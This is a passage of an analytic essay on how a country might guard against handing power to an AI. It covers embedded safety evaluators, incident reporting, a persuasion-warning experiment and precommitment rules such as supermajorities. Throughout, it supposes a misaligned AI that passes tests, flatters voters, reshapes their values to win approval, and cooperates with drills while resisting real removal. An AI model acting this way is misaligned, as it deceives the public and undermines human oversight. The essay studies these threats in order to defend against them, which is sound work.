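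OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

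Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. They can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that this falls far short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to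 deepen the relationships.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the more basic objection that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the evaluators to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, which might answer part of this objection.

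Even an honest inspection can be useless if outsiders can't tell how good it was. Suppose a careful evaluator would clear every aligned system and one in ten misaligned ones, while a lenient evaluator would clear everything. A voter who starts with a probability of p = 0.3 that the system is aligned, and knows the evaluator was careful, should move to 0.81 after a clean report and accept AI rule. A voter with the same starting p who thinks the two kinds of evaluator are equally likely should move only to 0.44 and refuse it. Someone like Martin might assume, without checking, that the evaluator was careful.

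In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, also points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control. Evaluators must therefore make difficult judgments, which makes their evidence more important.

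None of this would change Ruth's vote. But inspectors might help people who haven't yet changed as she has, for instance by finding that a system's training rewards it for making users fond of it. They would have to report this while most people still minded.

### Incident reports and independent advice

A misaligned system might pass its tests but make a mistake in ordinary use. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes quick reporting of incidents as one of four international guardrails. If reporting is reliable, voters can also learn something from a lack of reports.

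Suppose a misaligned system has a 20% chance each year of causing a serious incident, and an aligned one has a 2% chance. If developers report every incident, ten years with no reports should raise a voter's p from 0.3 to 0.77. If they report only half, the same ten years should raise it to 0.53, which isn't enough for a yes vote. A voter who wrongly assumed complete reporting would therefore be falsely reassured. A patient system might also avoid incidents, and then even complete reporting would reveal little.

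People also need advice that doesn't come through the AI they are judging. A safety inspectorate could keep its own engineers, computers and records, and bring in experts from abroad. The Prime Minister's Office has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A second AI would be a less reliable adviser if it had similar training and the same biases as the first.

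Ruth doesn't need more facts about the AI. Independent newspapers and friends who seldom use it might still help her before her values change, by keeping her in touch with people who care about governing themselves.

### Warning people about persuasion

A much easier defence is to warn people that an AI may be trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 3,208 Americans. Participants answered questions about their views on a political topic, talked to a language model instructed to change those views, and then answered the same questions again. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a general warning that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to manipulate, and that they may present only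 one side.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers combined four attitude questions with a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 questions from a US election survey. Some also saw a specific warning that disclosed which side the model would argue for.

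The general warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and by 3.2 in the second, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The general and specific warnings together reduced it by 3.5 points, which was not significantly different from the effect of the general warning alone. Across both experiments, warnings cut persuasion by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), an average reduction of only about two points.

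The comparison between the warnings is also imprecise. The second experiment had about 27 people for each combination of topic and condition, and its estimate for each warning could be off by more than three points in either direction. The result is still encouraging, because a general warning seemed to help about as much as one that disclosed the model's aim. The researchers could disclose that aim because they had chosen it, but nobody in Martin's country knows the AI's aim.

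A warning might make Martin more sceptical of the AI's arguments for its own safety, but it would do less to reduce the confidence he gained from ten years of accurate forecasts. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on contested political issues.

Some of their questions were close to questions about values. One was whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. The warnings' effects didn't differ significantly between topics, but with so few people per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

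The theory behind the warnings is that people resist when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. A warning might therefore help Ruth against a chatbot that openly argues for AI rule. It would probably help less against affection for an AI companion or a writing assistant's small suggestions, because she might not see either as persuasion. She might also read the warning, agree with it and still like her new values. The experiments tested only one warning before one conversation, and over ten years Ruth might stop noticing it.

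Warnings could do harm if they made people resist good advice. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after warnings. The estimated drop was 0.8 points out of 100, and a drop of more than 2.4 would be surprising given their data. They did not test persuasion for good ends, such as correcting a conspiracy theory. If a warning halved the effect of that persuasion too, a conversation might reduce a false belief by 10% instead of 20%. But Costello and colleagues' corrections still worked on people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds, so people may be able to discount one-sided arguments without ignoring good evidence.

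### Protecting values before they change

An AI that is rewarded for people's future approval can gain by changing what they approve of. Developers could remove that incentive by not rewarding a system for how people later feel about it. In Ruth's country, the government could pay the developer for fewer power cuts and more accurate forecasts instead of a higher approval rating. This would also remove one reason for the AI to flatter Martin, but a system with some other misaligned goal could still deceive him.

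Changing the training would probably not be enough. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because users in the Claude study often asked the model to decide for them. Anthropic's safeguards are mostly applied to individual exchanges, so they may miss a dependence that grows over months. The company recommends studying patterns across each user's conversations and teaching people to notice when they are giving up their own judgment.

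Kulveit makes a similar proposal about successionism in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. People who know that an idea can spread because it relieves distress may be more careful when they feel drawn to it, especially if it makes them the hero. Kulveit calls this awareness only a "weak antibody". The warning experiments give this proposal some indirect support, but they tested resistance to a chatbot's arguments rather than to a comforting idea.

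Kulveit also wants better arguments for humanity. He argues that people could still become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before considering a handover. He also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that nobody understands consciousness or value well enough to risk replacing humanity. He adds that an AI that gets better at persuading people about morality hasn't necessarily learned anything about morality. He rejects the popular argument that AI can't do much, because it will become less convincing as AI improves. He also rejects the popular argument that AIs couldn't possibly matter morally, because it is unsound and AIs will argue against it themselves.

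Such arguments could change Martin's vote as well as Ruth's if they led both to value human rule highly enough. But a campaign that did this would also be changing their values. One commenter who turned Kulveit's points into slogans later felt uneasy about manufacturing ammunition. Another worried that catchy phrases polarise people, and thought working institutions might make a better case. Arguments that people can examine and reject seem fair, but slogans designed to spread are harder to distinguish from the influence they are meant to counter.

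### Two rules for a handover

A country could also adopt a rule before anyone proposes a handover of power. The rule could, for example, allow a handover only when the AI is shown to be safe, but such a rule fails if the people who apply it are falsely reassured. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a November 2026 letter in which the AI Security Institute told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there is no known way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

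The next day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. This rule would apply even to an AI that passes its tests. It is not yet law, but Burnham hopes to make it the basis of an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the MP Liam Byrne asks whether companies will cooperate, given Anthropic's redactions. Burnham replies that some people in the industry have said intervention is needed.

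In the referendum model, the unconditional rule always leaves humans in power, which is worth 60 to voters. The conditional rule does better on average only if fewer than 2/7 of misaligned systems would pass the safety test, and nobody currently knows that share.

Voters can repeal either rule. Ruth would vote to repeal both, since she wants AI rule whatever an inspection finds. Martin would accept the conditional rule because he thinks the AI meets it, but he would vote to repeal the unconditional one. His false belief could therefore still do harm under the unconditional rule. But that rule does prevent officials from handing over power just because they have a safety certificate. They first have to argue openly for repeal, which gives critics time to object.

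The unconditional rule can also fail while it is still in force. If a minister signs a thousand AI decisions a day without reading them, people may wrongly believe that a human is in control. This belief is easier to check than a belief about the AI's goals. For one weekend a year, engineers could run the grid without the AI and the police could take orders only from people. A patient AI might cooperate with this drill but resist a real attempt to remove it. The drill would still show whether people remembered how to do the work.

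### Waiting periods, repeated votes and supermajorities

Voters can repeal either rule, so the difficulty of repeal matters. A country could require a waiting period between the vote and the handover. If inspectors have a 3% chance each month of discovering misalignment, a two-year wait gives them about a 52% chance of finding it while people still hold power. In the timing example, the same two years after a handover gave them only a 31% chance of finding it early enough. But two years is short compared with the ten years it took Ruth to change, and she would keep talking to the AI throughout the wait.

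Repeated votes would protect against temporary enthusiasm. Suppose a clever campaign gives the yes side a 30% chance of winning any one vote. If the results are independent, its chance of winning three in a row is less than 3%. But if people's values have permanently changed, the results won't be independent, and the third vote will probably go the same way as the first.

Supermajority requirements slow both routes. Suppose support for self-government falls steadily from 80% to 40% in ten years, and everyone who abandons it votes for the AI. The AI would reach a simple majority after seven and a half years and, if the decline continued at the same rate, a two-thirds majority after a little under twelve. The higher threshold would give the country about four more years, which would help only if people used the time to act.

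The two-thirds requirement should apply only to giving power away. If taking it back also required two-thirds, a minority of just over a third could keep the AI in power.

### Binding people who may change their minds

Rules like these are a form of precommitment, in which people limit their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). But in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he was more sceptical of applying the idea to constitutions, because the people who write them often bind others.

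Thomas Jefferson made a related complaint in 1789. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every law should expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that this would leave people constantly uncertain about their rights, and that later generations owe something for what earlier ones built.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives a counterexample to Ulysses in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Bridget has long been torn about religion. She decides in favour of faith, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. Later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. If the friend refuses, she is taking one side in Bridget's argument with herself, not protecting her from temporary madness. Ruth's younger self might similarly be trying to win a moral argument by preventing her older self from acting on what she has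 since concluded.

Entrenched rules can also protect serious wrongs. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. A permanent ban on AI rule might prevent people from correcting an as yet unrecognised injustice towards AIs. It would also stop people from acting on justified trust. If the AI were aligned, the country would get 60 every year instead of 100.

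One reply is that people can reconsider a refusal but may not be able to undo a handover. Suppose the model's values are points per year, counted over 100 years. A voter with a well-founded p of 0.79 could hand over power now, or wait ten years and then hand it over unless the AI has been exposed as misaligned. If the AI is aligned, waiting loses 400 points. If it is misaligned, waiting gains 600 points over the ten years, plus another 5,400 if the AI is exposed. Waiting is therefore better on average if the chance of exposing a misaligned AI in that time is above about 17%. Ruth would reject this calculation because she values even misaligned AI rule above human rule, so she counts every year of waiting as a loss.

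Another reply is that a rule can be hard to repeal without being permanent. Kulveit does not rule out a wiser humanity choosing some form of handover later. Real moral change can survive a long delay, although people who would have benefited sooner lose out. If the AI had been aligned, Martin's generation would be among them.

Waldron's objection is harder to answer, because the rule would restrain Ruth equally whether an AI had corrupted her or she had outgrown a prejudice. But a misaligned AI would gain control of a country by changing people's values, and no such incentive lay behind the books that made Bridget doubt. That seems a good enough reason to make people wait and vote again before they make a decision they cannot reverse, but it is a poor reason to restrict decisions they can easily reverse, such as letting an AI advise the budget office.

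### The defences compared

In the table, "tested" means an experiment has measured the defence's effect on people's views. Only the two experiments on warnings did this, and they measured political opinions, not views on a handover.

| Defence | Against false reassurance | Against changed values | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Helps if evaluators are competent and can publish enough | Helps only by exposing manipulation early | Argued; evaluators began working inside the companies in 2026 |
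| Incident reporting | Helps if reporting is complete and the AI doesn't avoid incidents | Little effect | Argued |
| Advice independent of the AI | Helps | May keep older values familiar | Argued |
| Warnings about persuasion | May weaken the AI's arguments, but not trust from a good record | May help against open persuasion | Tested on political opinions |
| Not training for future approval | Removes one cause | Removes one cause | Argued, with formal models |
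| Awareness and pro-human ideas | Help if people come to value human rule more | May help | Argued |
| Waiting periods and repeated votes | Help if evidence emerges | Stop temporary enthusiasm | Argued |
| Supermajorities | Delay a handover | Delay a handover | Argued |
| "Only when shown to be safe" | Fails if the test is misleading | Fails if voters repeal it | Argued |
| "Humans always keep control" | Needs no safety test, but reassured voters can repeal it | Lasts until voters repeal it | Argued |
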